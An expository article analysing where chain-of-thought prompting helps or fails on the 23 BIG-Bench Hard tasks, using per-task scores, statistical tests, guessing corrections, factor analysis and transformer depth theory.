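# Where chain-of-thought prompting fails: algorithmic and knowledge-dependent tasks in BIG-Bench Hard

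## What are chain-of-thought prompting and BIG-Bench Hard?

Chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting has a language model write out intermediate reasoning steps before it answers. BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a suite of 23 tasks that researchers picked in 2022 because language models did badly on them. CoT prompting greatly raises accuracy on most BBH tasks that a short procedure can solve. On many of the tasks that depend on world knowledge, common sense or intuition about language, it has little effect or lowers accuracy.

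*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 on BIG-Bench Hard with and without written steps. When the model wrote out its steps, its average accuracy rose from 41 to 71 per cent on the 11 algorithmic tasks. On the 12 natural-language tasks the average rose from 67 to 74 per cent, though accuracy fell on four of them. The average across all 23 tasks rose from 55 to 72 per cent, above the average human rater's 68.

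### Answering with and without written steps

A language model estimates what text is likely to follow a given text. It answers a question by continuing a text, called the prompt, that contains the question. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes few-shot prompts, which include a few examples of the task, from zero-shot prompts, which include none. Each worked question and answer in a few-shot prompt is called an exemplar.

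In direct answering, the model is prompted to give its answer without writing any reasoning. CoT prompting has it write the steps first. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) shows both kinds of answer to one item from BIG-Bench Hard, which asks whether the Boolean expression "not ( ( not not True ) )" is true or false. The direct answer is the single word "False". The CoT answer first states the order of precedence, which is brackets, "not", "and", then "or". It names the inner bracket A and reduces it from "not not True" to "not False" and then to True. Substituting that value into the whole expression gives "not True", so the final answer is again "False". The CoT answer includes each intermediate value in the text, where the model can use it for the next step, whereas direct answering requires the model to evaluate the entire expression before writing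 anything.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting its name. It modified the usual few-shot prompt by inserting a short written solution between the question and answer of each exemplar. In one exemplar, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The ordinary version gives only the answer, 11, while the CoT version first works out that two cans make six balls and that five plus six is 11. Given such exemplars, a large model writes a similar solution for the new question. Gains appeared only once models reached around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model); smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains.

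Kojima and colleagues then showed that chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting can work without exemplars. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and fed that reasoning back with a second cue for the final answer. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, this zero-shot CoT method raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent.

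### Where the 23 tasks came from

BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a subset of BIG-Bench, a community benchmark. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, counts 204 BIG-Bench tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues created BBH in 2022 by filtering these tasks, and Schaeffer and colleagues list the filters. Suzgun's team dropped tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples or no human-rater baseline, along with tasks that a program could not score by multiple choice or exact match. Finally, they removed every task on which the best reported model already beat the average human rater.

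"Hard" therefore meant harder for models than for the average rater, whose scores varied widely by task. In the human scores that Li and colleagues reproduce, the average rater got 91 per cent on formal fallacies, a task about whether arguments are valid, but only 10 per cent on multi-step arithmetic.

Two of the 23 tasks, logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, come in versions with three, five and seven objects, so the benchmark has 27 files. Suzgun and colleagues included at most 250 questions in each file, and all but three files have that many. Causal judgement has 187, snarks 178 and penguins in a table 146. The benchmark has 6,511 questions in total.

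Each task also comes with three exemplars, whose reasoning the suite's creators wrote by hand. Most published CoT results on BBH use these exemplars or lightly edited versions of them. Schaeffer and colleagues found logical errors in the exemplars for at least three tasks, and the suite's creators confirmed them. In one exemplar, a value of −41 becomes −61 partway through the working, but the final answer is still correct.

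BBH scores do not always measure the same thing. Kearns used results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, which lacked full results for four of the 23 tasks. The leaderboard's software counts the option letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer. The model writes no reasoning, so those scores cannot be used to measure what CoT prompting adds.

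### Procedures, facts and judgements

Papers usually divide the suite into 11 algorithmic tasks and 12 natural-language tasks, which they label "NLP". *Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) describes the algorithmic tasks as ones that can be solved by extracting the relevant items from the question with simple rules and then applying an algorithm. The NLP tasks also follow a high-level strategy, but individual steps require language understanding or knowledge that is hard to write down as rules.

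Tracking shuffled objects is a clear example of an algorithmic task. In an item that Kearns reprints, Alice holds a yellow ball, Bob a blue one and Claire a pink one. Claire and Alice swap, then Alice and Bob, then Claire and Bob. Which ball does Bob have at the end? Anyone can work out from the question alone that it is yellow, by listing who holds what and updating the list after each swap.

In sports understanding, by contrast, the model must judge whether a sentence is plausible, for example "Bam Adebayo scored a reverse layup in the Western Conference Finals." The answer in the key is yes, even though Adebayo made his name with Miami, an Eastern Conference team. This suggests that the test is only whether the player, the action and the event belong to one sport. Cohen and Cohen reduce the task to much the same routine: find the sport for each phrase, then check that the sports agree.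 The check is trivial, but the model must already know the sports, because the question doesn't state that Adebayo plays basketball or that a layup is a basketball shot. Wei and colleagues wrote a chain that uses this kind of knowledge for a similar sentence, about João Moutinho catching a pass in the NFC championship: Moutinho is a soccer player, the NFC championship belongs to American football, so the answer is no.

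Such knowledge is usually called parametric knowledge. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) defines it as knowledge that a model memorises into its parameters during pre-training, the long first stage of training on large bodies of text. This excludes facts supplied in the prompt or looked up elsewhere. A model can store a fact without being able to produce it on demand, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) treats storage and recall separately. It tests for storage by giving the model the original source text, cut off just before the fact, and checking whether the model completes it. A wrong answer about Moutinho could therefore come from a fact that the model never learned or from one that it failed to retrieve.

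Snarks is a judgement task, in the sense that its correct answer is what people would typically say. It requires no procedure and few facts. The model sees two nearly identical sentences and picks the sarcastic one. In one pair, the first sentence is "Yes, because having interests and actively researching them is a huge waste", and the second ends in "deal" instead of "waste". The first is correct because people hear it as sarcasm. Causal judgement questions explicitly ask how a typical person would answer. In one story, a man aims at his neighbour, loses his grip and hits him only because the bullet bounces off a boulder. The model is asked whether the man shot his neighbour intentionally, and the answer in the key is no.

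A finer division has four categories: algorithmic and multi-step arithmetic reasoning, natural language understanding, use of world knowledge, and multilingual knowledge and reasoning. *SELF-DISCOVER* (Zhou, Pujara and colleagues, 2024) credits this division to the suite's creators. *Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (Do, Doddipatla and Knill, 2025) names example tasks for each category, and the order of its results indicates where the remaining tasks go. The two schemes compare as follows.

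| Task | What the model must do | Four-way category |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic tasks** | | |
| Boolean expressions | Evaluate an expression built from True, False, "and", "or" and "not" | Algorithmic |
| Dyck languages | Close a string of nested brackets correctly | Algorithmic |
| Geometric shapes | Name the shape that a set of drawing commands traces | Algorithmic |
| Logical deduction | Put objects in order from clues about their positions | Algorithmic |
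| Multi-step arithmetic | Compute a nested arithmetic expression | Algorithmic |
| Navigate | Say whether a series of moves leads back to the start | Algorithmic |
| Object counting | Count the members of one class, such as fruits, in a list | World knowledge |
| Temporal sequences | Find when a person was free during the day | Algorithmic |
| Tracking shuffled objects | Follow a series of swaps | Algorithmic |
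| Web of lies | Work out whether the last speaker in a chain tells the truth | World knowledge |
| Word sorting | Put a list of words in order | Algorithmic |
| **Natural-language tasks** | | |
| Causal judgement | Say how a typical person would judge cause or intention | World knowledge |
| Date understanding | Infer a date from a few sentences | World knowledge |
| Disambiguation QA | Say what a pronoun refers to, or that it is ambiguous | Language understanding |
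| Formal fallacies | Say whether an argument follows from its premises | Algorithmic |
| Hyperbaton | Pick the sentence with its adjectives in the right order | Language understanding |
| Movie recommendation | Pick the film most like those in a list | World knowledge |
| Penguins in a table | Answer a question about a small table | World knowledge |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | Answer a question about the colours of objects on a surface | World knowledge |
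| Ruin names | Pick the small edit that makes a name funny | World knowledge |
| Salient translation error detection | Identify the type of error in a translation from German | Multilingual |
| Snarks | Pick the sarcastic sentence of two | Language understanding |
| Sports understanding | Say whether a sentence about sport is plausible | World knowledge |

The schemes disagree about three tasks. Formal fallacies is a natural-language task in the two-way split and an algorithmic one in the four-way split, while object counting and web of lies are algorithmic in the two-way split and fall under world knowledge in the four-way split. Object counting arguably does test world knowledge, since the model has to know that a nectarine is a fruit and a clarinet is not. Web of lies is harder to defend as a test of world knowledge, because its speakers are invented and the question states everything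 that matters about them. Date understanding has also been classified in different ways. Wei and colleagues put it under common sense, while Kojima and colleagues put it under logical reasoning, on the grounds that it needs little prior knowledge.

Li and colleagues offer a more mechanical test. In their method, the model writes a program for each question, a Python interpreter runs the lines it can, and the model supplies the results of the rest. In one variant, they used only the interpreter to run the programs. Accuracy dropped to zero on nine of the 12 natural-language tasks, but it reached 59 per cent on date understanding, 64 on coloured objects and 88 on penguins in a table. Those three tasks are more procedural than the "natural-language" label suggests. Among the algorithmic tasks, nine scored 93 per cent or more, while logical deduction and navigate scored zero. Those two zeros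 reflect how the programs were written more than the tasks themselves, since a programmer could fully code a procedure for either task.

### CoT gain, and what the suite is still good for

CoT gain is accuracy with CoT prompting minus accuracy with direct answering, in percentage points. For text-davinci-003, it is 30 points on the algorithmic tasks and 7 on the natural-language tasks. Part of that difference reflects the starting points. Accuracy on the algorithmic tasks started at 41 per cent, leaving 59 points of possible improvement, and CoT prompting achieved about half of that. The natural-language tasks had 33 points of possible improvement, and CoT prompting achieved about a fifth. The contrast is smaller when gains are measured as a share of the possible improvement, but it remains.

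The gain from chain-of-thought prompting also depends on the model and the prompt. When Li and colleagues replaced each task's exemplars with exemplars from other tasks, the average gain for the same model fell from 17 points to 5. With zero-shot prompts, Zhou and colleagues measured a gain of 4 points for Google's PaLM 2-L and 17 for OpenAI's GPT-4.

BBH is no longer a useful measure of how capable the best models are. In 2024, Cohen and Cohen reported an average of 85.5 per cent for one of Anthropic's Sonnet models with CoT prompts, including perfect scores on temporal sequences, tracking shuffled objects and web of lies. Stronger models have since come close to full marks on many of the tasks, and a harder successor suite now exists. BBH remains useful for comparing kinds of task under controlled conditions. Researchers can test one model on all 23 tasks with and without CoT, using three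 exemplars per task and automatic scoring throughout, so a large difference in gain between two tasks probably has something to do with the tasks themselves. The control is imperfect, since guessing scores 50 per cent on snarks and almost nothing on word sorting. People also wrote a separate set of chains for each task, so a small gain may also reflect a poor set of exemplars.

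## Which tasks in the suite gain from step-by-step prompting, and which do not?

Chain-of-thought prompting raised text-davinci-003's accuracy by 17 to 52 points on 13 of the 23 tasks. It made little difference on the other ten, where the change ranged from a six-point drop to a one-point gain.

These figures come from a 2023 paper by Li and colleagues, who gave text-davinci-003 three exemplars per task. Far stronger models have since replaced it, but the results are still useful because the paper gives the model's score on all 23 tasks under both kinds of prompt. For the newer models they tried, Li and colleagues reported only averages for the whole suite.

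The table ranks the tasks by CoT gain within each of the two usual categories. The guessing column gives the expected accuracy of random answers. The averages use the rounded task scores, so their last digit is approximate.

| Task | Guessing (%) | Average human (%) | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithmic tasks** | | | | | |
| Object counting | 0 | 86 | 30 | 82 | +52 |
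| Multi-step arithmetic | 0 | 10 | 0 | 48 | +48 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 23 | 65 | 25 | 72 | +47 |
| Web of lies | 50 | 81 | 54 | 100 | +46 |
| Dyck languages | 1 | 48 | 6 | 50 | +44 |
| Navigate | 50 | 82 | 58 | 94 | +36 |
| Temporal sequences | 25 | 91 | 38 | 60 | +22 |
| Geometric shapes | 12 | 54 | 48 | 66 | +18 |
| Logical deduction | 23 | 40 | 49 | 66 | +17 |
| Boolean expressions | 50 | 79 | 88 | 89 | +1 |
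| Word sorting | 0 | 63 | 51 | 50 | −1 |
| *Average of 11* | 21.3 | 63.5 | 40.6 | 70.6 | +30.0 |
| **Natural-language tasks** | | | | | |
| Sports understanding | 50 | 71 | 72 | 96 | +24 |
| Date understanding | 17 | 77 | 61 | 84 | +23 |
| Reasoning about coloured objects | 12 | 75 | 64 | 87 | +23 |
| Penguins in a table | 0 (20) | 78 | 62 | 82 | +20 |
| Hyperbaton | 50 | 75 | 63 | 64 | +1 |
| Snarks | 50 | 77 | 70 | 71 | +1 |
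| Causal judgement | 50 | 70 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Formal fallacies | 25 (50) | 91 | 56 | 56 | 0 |
| Disambiguation QA | 33 | 67 | 70 | 68 | −2 |
| Movie recommendation | 25 | 61 | 85 | 81 | −4 |
| Salient translation error detection | 17 | 37 | 66 | 61 | −5 |
| Ruin names | 25 | 78 | 76 | 70 | −6 |
| *Average of 12* | 29.5 (33.3) | 71.4 | 67.4 | 73.7 | +6.3 |
| *Average of all 23* | 25.6 (27.5) | 67.7 | 54.6 | 72.2 | +17.6 |

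Two of the printed guessing rates do not match the number of answer options. Li and colleagues give 25 per cent for formal fallacies, but Kearns lists two options per question, so guessing should score 50 per cent. Penguins in a table has five options, so guessing should score 20 per cent, not the printed zero. The corrected figures are in brackets.

### What the averages hide

Step-by-step prompting raised the average score on the algorithmic tasks by 30 points. Nine of the 11 tasks gained, by 37 points on average, while Boolean expressions and word sorting stayed flat. The model already evaluated 88 per cent of the Boolean expressions correctly when it answered directly, which left at most 12 points to gain. Word sorting had more room to improve, but the model got about half the lists wrong whether or not it wrote out steps.

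The average gain of 6.3 points on the natural-language tasks, calculated from the task scores, is misleading because each of the 12 tasks either gained at least 20 points or gained no more than one. Sports understanding, date understanding, coloured objects and penguins in a table gained 90 points between them. The other eight tasks lost 15 points between them, and their average fell from 68.8 per cent with direct answering to 66.9 per cent with CoT prompting.

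The usual labels, "algorithmic" and "natural-language", still predict fairly well which tasks gain from step-by-step prompting. The rule that every algorithmic task gains and no natural-language task does is correct for 17 of the 23 tasks. The six exceptions are four natural-language tasks that gained and two algorithmic tasks that did not.

### Moving three tasks to the other category

A Python interpreter alone could often solve three of the four tasks (date understanding, coloured objects and penguins in a table), and all three are procedural once the question is understood. A question about penguins comes with a small table of names, ages, heights and weights, and the model has to filter, sort or count the rows. A question about coloured objects lists the objects on a surface and asks, for instance, how many are neither red nor blue. Date understanding requires calendar arithmetic on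 a date that the question gives or implies. These tasks require the model to understand some language first, but so does tracking shuffled objects, which is generally considered algorithmic.

With these tasks moved across, there are 14 procedural tasks and nine others, and the averages change as follows.

| Grouping | Tasks | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, usual labels | 11 | 40.6 | 70.6 | +30.0 |
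| Natural-language, usual labels | 12 | 67.4 | 73.7 | +6.3 |
| Algorithmic plus the three moved tasks | 14 | 45.3 | 73.6 | +28.3 |
| Natural-language without them | 9 | 69.1 | 70.1 | +1.0 |

The remaining gain of one point comes entirely from sports understanding. The new grouping sorts 20 of the 23 tasks correctly. The exceptions are Boolean expressions, word sorting and sports understanding.

A comparison with human raters gives some independent support. With direct answering, text-davinci-003 beat the average rater on six tasks, and with CoT prompting it did so on 15. The nine additional tasks were six algorithmic tasks plus date understanding, penguins and coloured objects. On the other nine natural-language tasks, CoT prompting did not change whether the model beat the average rater.

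Moving tasks after seeing their gains risks fitting the grouping to the results. The criterion does not mention gains, but applying it takes judgement, and formal fallacies is a hard case. Whether an argument is valid depends only on its logical form, so a mechanical procedure exists once someone has translated the sentences into logic. The four-way scheme already counts the task as algorithmic, and its CoT gain was zero. If it also moves to the procedural group, CoT raises that group from 46.0 to 72.4 per cent and the rest from 70.8 to 71.9. The procedural group still gains far more, but it then includes one more task that does not gain.

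Li and colleagues also sorted the tasks by a stricter rule: whether Python can execute the programs written for them or the language model has to supply some of the results. This rule moves the same three tasks into the executable group and logical deduction, navigate and temporal sequences out of it. The executable group then gains 29 points (44.5 to 73.6 per cent) and the other group gains 7 (63.9 to 70.9). The difference between the groups is almost the same as under the usual labels, although six tasks have changed groups.

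Category averages are therefore a poor guide to why a task benefits from written steps. Two different ways of grouping the tasks both give average gains of about 30 points for one group and 7 for the other, so the averages cannot show which grouping is better. The label "natural-language" describes how a question looks and covers both counting penguins and detecting sarcasm, so a claim that CoT prompting fails on language tasks should specify which tasks it means.

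Sports understanding doesn't fit the pattern, however the tasks are grouped. It relies on stored facts about athletes and sports, yet it gained more than any other natural-language task. It is therefore an important test of the idea that chains of thought leave out knowledge the task needs.

### How strong is the evidence that steps do harm?

Accuracy fell on four natural-language tasks: ruin names by six points, salient translation error detection by five, movie recommendation by four and disambiguation QA by two. These drops are evidence that written steps made the model worse only if they are larger than the variation expected by chance.

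Each of these tasks has 250 questions. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.7 and *n* = 250, this is 2.9 percentage points. The difference between two independent runs has a standard error of √2 × 2.9, or about 4.1 points, because their variances add. A difference must be roughly twice that, about eight points, to be statistically significant at the conventional five per cent level.

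None of the four drops in accuracy under step-by-step prompting is statistically significant. The drop is about 1.5 standard errors on ruin names, 1.2 on both movie recommendation and translation errors, and 0.5 on disambiguation QA. Detecting a true drop from 70 to 65 per cent four times out of five would take about 1,400 questions under each kind of prompt, more than five times as many as a task in the suite provides.

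Pooling the eight flat natural-language tasks gives a more precise estimate, an average change of −1.9 points with a standard error of about 1.5 and a 95 per cent interval of roughly −5 to +1. This is weak evidence of harm and much better evidence that the gain on these tasks was small or absent. Among the 13 tasks that improved, even the least certain gain, 20 points on penguins in a table (which has only 146 questions), is nearly four standard errors from zero.

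These calculations treat the two runs as independent, but they are paired because the model answered the same questions under both prompts. McNemar's test accounts for this by using only the questions that the model got right under one prompt and wrong under the other. Let *b* be the number it got right with direct prompting and wrong with CoT prompting, and *c* the number it got wrong with direct prompting and right with CoT prompting. If CoT prompting made no difference to overall accuracy, *b* and *c* should be about equal. The test measures the imbalance as (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*).

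On ruin names, a drop of six points means that *b* exceeds *c* by 15 questions. If 20 answers went from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the statistic is 15/√25 = 3, which is strong evidence of harm. If 60 got worse and 45 got better, the drop is still six points, but the statistic is 15/√105, about 1.5, and the drop could easily be noise. The threshold for significance is a little under 60 changed answers. Li and colleagues report only the accuracy for each task, so readers cannot tell which case applies.

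Cohen and Cohen's results help in judging whether differences of this size are meaningful. They compared ordinary CoT prompts with a version that rewrites each chain as a trace of named steps, using one of Anthropic's Sonnet models and about 190 questions for most tasks. Only five of the 23 differences were statistically significant, the smallest being 8.4 points. Differences of 4.9 points on word sorting and 3.8 points on date understanding were not significant.

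Their results also vary with how the chains are written, which a standard error computed over the questions does not capture. On hyperbaton, the model scored 86 per cent with the ordinary chains and 98 per cent with the rewritten ones. On geometric shapes, its score fell from 53 per cent to 40 with the rewritten chains. Both sets of prompts use the same examples and closely matching reasoning. A flat result for one set of exemplars, such as the single point that text-davinci-003 gained on hyperbaton, may therefore reflect how the chains were written. Gains may also depend on this. When Li and colleagues had three people independently write code-style exemplars for logical deduction, accuracy ranged from 43 to 64 per cent.

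### Do other models divide the tasks in the same way?

Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the results that the suite's creators had published and found that Codex, an OpenAI model trained heavily on code, benefited more from CoT prompting than InstructGPT or Google's PaLM 540B. In their own tests of Codex, its high average with CoT prompting came from large improvements on the algorithmic tasks, which masked mediocre improvements and some regressions on the natural-language tasks.

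Their scores closely matched the published ones on every task except word sorting. Word sorting scores also stayed unexpectedly flat for text-davinci-003, so the figure for this task is less reliable than the others. The task may be sensitive to details of the set-up because the model has to produce an entire list rather than choose an option.

Less evidence is accessible for later models. Li and colleagues report the following averages for the whole suite, with three exemplars per task unless otherwise noted in the table.

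| Model | Direct (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S, code variant | 49 | 61 | +12 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55 | 72 | +17 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 47 | 73 | +26 |
| gpt-4 | 69 | 88 | +19 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, zero-shot | 51 | 56 | +5 |
| gpt-4, zero-shot | 70 | 78 | +8 |

When the prompt included exemplars, the average gain was no smaller for GPT-4 than for text-davinci-003. Without exemplars, GPT-4's gain was less than half as large, at 8 points, but this estimate varies between studies, and Zhou and colleagues measured 17. None of these averages is broken down by task, so they don't show whether GPT-4 gained on the same 13 tasks.

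Cohen and Cohen give a breakdown by task for the Sonnet model, although they tested it only with written steps. Eight of the ten tasks that were flat for text-davinci-003 scored at least three points higher on Sonnet. Some rose much more. Word sorting went from 50 to 91 per cent, hyperbaton from 64 to 86, snarks from 71 to 89 and ruin names from 70 to 87. The other two tasks hardly changed. Formal fallacies went from 56 to 57 per cent and causal judgement from 64 to 65.

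A better model that writes out its steps can thus do well on most tasks where steps did not help an older model. Better training may explain all of the improvement, or the newer model may have made better use of its steps. Only a run with direct answering could show which. The figures rule out one explanation for the older results on tasks such as snarks and ruin names, that the answers are too arbitrary for any model to get right, but this remains possible for formal fallacies and causal judgement.

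### Guessing, shortcuts and faulty questions

A model's accuracy score includes correct guesses as well as problems it can solve. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) point out in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, their proposed replacement for the suite, that eight of the 23 tasks have only two possible answers and another five have at most five. The two-answer tasks are Boolean expressions, causal judgement, formal fallacies, hyperbaton, navigate, snarks, sports understanding and web of lies.

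A simple way to correct for guessing is to assume that a model solves a share *k* of the questions and picks answers to the rest at random. If a random pick is right with probability *g*, then accuracy is *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, so *k* = (*a* − *g*)/(1 − *g*). On a two-option task, this correction doubles every difference in accuracy. With step-by-step prompting, the corrected score on web of lies rises from 8 to 100 per cent. This gain of 92 points replaces object counting's as the largest. The corrected score rises from 16 to 88 per cent on navigate and from 44 to 92 per cent on sports understanding.

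When scores on all 23 tasks are adjusted for guessing, using the corrected rates, step-by-step prompting raises the algorithmic average from 26 to 66 per cent and the natural-language average from 48 to 57. The gains still differ widely, at 40 points and 9, so the number of answer options does not explain the contrast. The eight flat natural-language tasks average 46 per cent without the steps and 44 with them. Those scores left plenty of room for improvement, which counts against the idea that the steps added nothing because the model was already near its limit.

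The correction also distinguishes between tasks whose near-zero gains look alike in the raw table. Boolean expressions was mostly solved without steps, with a corrected score of about three-quarters, so it had little left to gain. Formal fallacies was mostly unsolved even with steps. Its corrected score is about 12 per cent, and its raw score of 56 is less than two standard errors above chance. Its lack of gain therefore needs explaining much more than that of Boolean expressions.

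Besides guessing, a model can use a shortcut to get the right answer without solving the problem. Each question in the geometric shapes task describes a shape as an SVG path, a series of text commands in which L draws a straight line. Kazemi and colleagues observe that whenever a path in this task contains three L commands, the answer is a triangle. A model can get those questions right by counting the Ls, without working out where any line goes. The 18-point gain on geometric shapes may therefore overstate how much writing out steps helps spatial reasoning, since listing the commands one by one also makes them easier to count.

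The Boolean expressions task has a different weakness, which is that each expression is also a valid line of Python. When Kazemi and colleagues added clauses to make the task harder, the model they were testing kept its high accuracy because it wrote the expression as a line of code and gave the result. The task became harder only after they replaced some of the True and False values with sentences such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."

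The questions in the suite are also short, averaging about 700 characters across tasks, and most need only a few steps of reasoning. The gains in the table therefore don't measure how much writing out the steps would help a model on a problem that needs dozens of them.

Some questions have no good answer. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked 200 questions from each of three tasks that also appear in the suite: object counting, logical deduction and navigate. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each one that at least one model answered differently from the key. They found nine object counting questions (4.5 per cent) that were contradictory, ambiguous or otherwise badly constructed, and none in the other two samples. These counts are lower bounds, because a flawed question was not inspected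 if every model gave the answer in the key.

An error rate of 4.5 per cent cannot produce a gain of 52 points on object counting. It would matter more for tasks where the disputed change is only four or five points. Those are mostly natural-language tasks, which Vendrow and colleagues did not check. While preparing their prompts for one of these tasks, movie recommendation, Cohen and Cohen found an exemplar that split the title "They Shoot Horses, Don't They" into two options. Such splits may also explain why Kearns lists six options for the task when Li and colleagues' guessing rate of 25 per cent implies four.

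The best human rater got full marks on most tasks but only 80 per cent on salient translation error detection, where the average rater scored 37 per cent. Either the questions are very hard for people or the key contains answers that a careful reader would dispute. If the key is disputable, a model that reasons its way to a defensible answer will sometimes be marked wrong, and a fall of five points on that task is weak evidence about the quality of the reasoning.

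### Do the categories correspond to separate abilities?

The labels assume that tasks in one category draw on a common ability. In psychology, construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Kearns (2026) applied this idea to the suite, using scores from 4,395 open models on 19 of the tasks. Scores on tests of the same ability should correlate across models, and scores on tests of different abilities should correlate less.

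The first condition holds almost too well. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64, where 1 means both tasks rank the models identically. Part of this is because larger models tend to do better at everything, and the average fell to 0.48 after Kearns removed the effect of model size. Correlations varied widely between pairs, from 0.93 for penguins in a table and coloured objects, which both involve looking up attributes in a list, to only 0.11 for sports understanding and web of lies.

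Kearns used factor analysis to look for the abilities behind these patterns. The method represents each model's scores as **x** = **Lf** + **e**, where **f** holds the model's levels on a few hidden abilities, called factors, **L** records how heavily each task depends on each factor, and **e** is task-specific error. Standard factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which tracked model size and accounted for 72 per cent of the variation shared across tasks. Kearns then built a version in which the number of parameters can influence each factor. That version split the shared variation more evenly, with three main factors accounting for 41, 36 and 14 per cent.

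The factors cut across the two categories. The table sets the tasks that Kearns names for each factor beside their CoT gains on text-davinci-003.

| Factor | Tasks that depend on it | CoT gains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First, improves earliest as models grow | Object counting, date understanding, penguins in a table, Boolean expressions, movie recommendation | +52, +23, +20, +1, −4 |
| Second, improves later | Logical deduction, snarks, causal judgement, formal fallacies, ruin names | +17, +1, 0, 0, −6 |
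| Third, present mostly in the largest models | Tracking shuffled objects, temporal sequences | +47, +22 |

The first factor groups two algorithmic tasks with three natural-language ones, and the second groups logical deduction with sarcasm and humour. On this evidence, the "algorithmic" and "natural-language" categories do not correspond to two separate abilities that vary between models. The near-perfect correlation between the penguins and coloured objects tasks does fit the decision to move those two tasks together.

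The gains only partly follow the factors. Both tasks under the third factor gained, and four of the five under the second stayed flat. Under the first, however, the gains on object counting and movie recommendation differ by 56 points. Models that do well on one of these tasks when answering directly tend to do well on the other, yet written steps greatly improved object counting and didn't help with movie recommendation. The CoT gain therefore depends on more than a model's ability to do the task when answering directly.

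The evidence for these factors is limited. Kearns let the data determine them and interpreted them afterwards, so their descriptions are interpretations of the results, not tested hypotheses. When Kearns used the factors to predict scores on tasks left out of the analysis, they did better on average than a method based on principal components, with a mean squared error of 1.16 against 1.47, but the difference was not statistically significant. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, since the 4,576 models on the leaderboard shared only 64 architectures. Every score came from models that wrote no reasoning, so it is unknown whether the same three groups would appear if the models had written out their steps.

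## Why do written steps help on algorithmic tasks?

Written steps help on algorithmic tasks mainly because they let a model save intermediate results. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, and a task such as tracking shuffled objects needs a series of updates that each depend on the one before. A model that answers directly has to make all the updates within the computation for the answer. With chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting, it can write down the result of each update and use it to make the next.

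### One pass through the layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It passes these lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings information to a token's position from earlier positions, and a small network transforms the result. The numbers at the last position in the final layer determine the next token. The open models tested in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) have between 28 and 64 layers.

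A transformer layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If the second step of a calculation needs the result of the first, a later layer has to compute it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one pass. A longer question adds positions, which the model processes in parallel, but it doesn't add layers.

Once the model has written a token, that token enters the bottom layer as input to the next pass. A result that took the whole stack to compute is then available from the start. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe this as resetting the depth of the intermediate result to zero. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues whose scores fill the task table.)

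Take the item in which Alice, Bob and Claire start with a yellow, a blue and a pink ball.

| | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | yellow | blue | pink |
| Claire and Alice swap | pink | blue | yellow |
| Alice and Bob swap | blue | pink | yellow |
| Claire and Bob swap | blue | yellow | pink |

With CoT prompting, the model writes something like one row of this table after each swap. To write each row, it needs only the previous row and that swap, so the tenth row would take no more work than the first.

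When the model answers directly, it has no written rows to read, so it must produce "yellow" in the forward pass that follows the question. It could do this by tracing Bob's ball backwards. Bob got it from Claire in the third swap. Claire took no part in the second swap, so she already held it after the first, when she got it from Alice, who started with yellow. The model cannot look up Claire's ball until it has processed the third swap, or Alice's until it has traced Claire's, so these lookups must happen in successive layers. A model could shorten the path by combining neighbouring swaps in parallel, which would reduce eight swaps to three rounds, but the number of rounds would still grow with the number of swaps, and the number of layers is fixed.

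When answering directly, text-davinci-003 did barely better than guessing on this task, apparently because its training did not produce weights that perform the three lookups in the right order without writing anything down. A shortage of layers doesn't explain the result, since three lookups are few compared with dozens of layers. Writing out a row is easier to learn than doing the lookups internally.

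### What the theory proves and what it leaves open

Theorists have studied which problems a transformer could solve with the best possible weights. Essentially all known results place transformers without CoT inside the class TC⁰, according to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026). TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve when the number of components grows only polynomially with input length. More components can work in parallel on a longer input, but the number of successive stages stays the same.

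*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses how the number of written steps affects which problems a slightly generalised transformer can solve. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not identify a concrete reasoning problem that so few steps would help with. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can imitate any finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. Such a machine can track shuffled objects by treating each possible arrangement as a state (six for three objects, 5,040 for seven) and changing state with each swap. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

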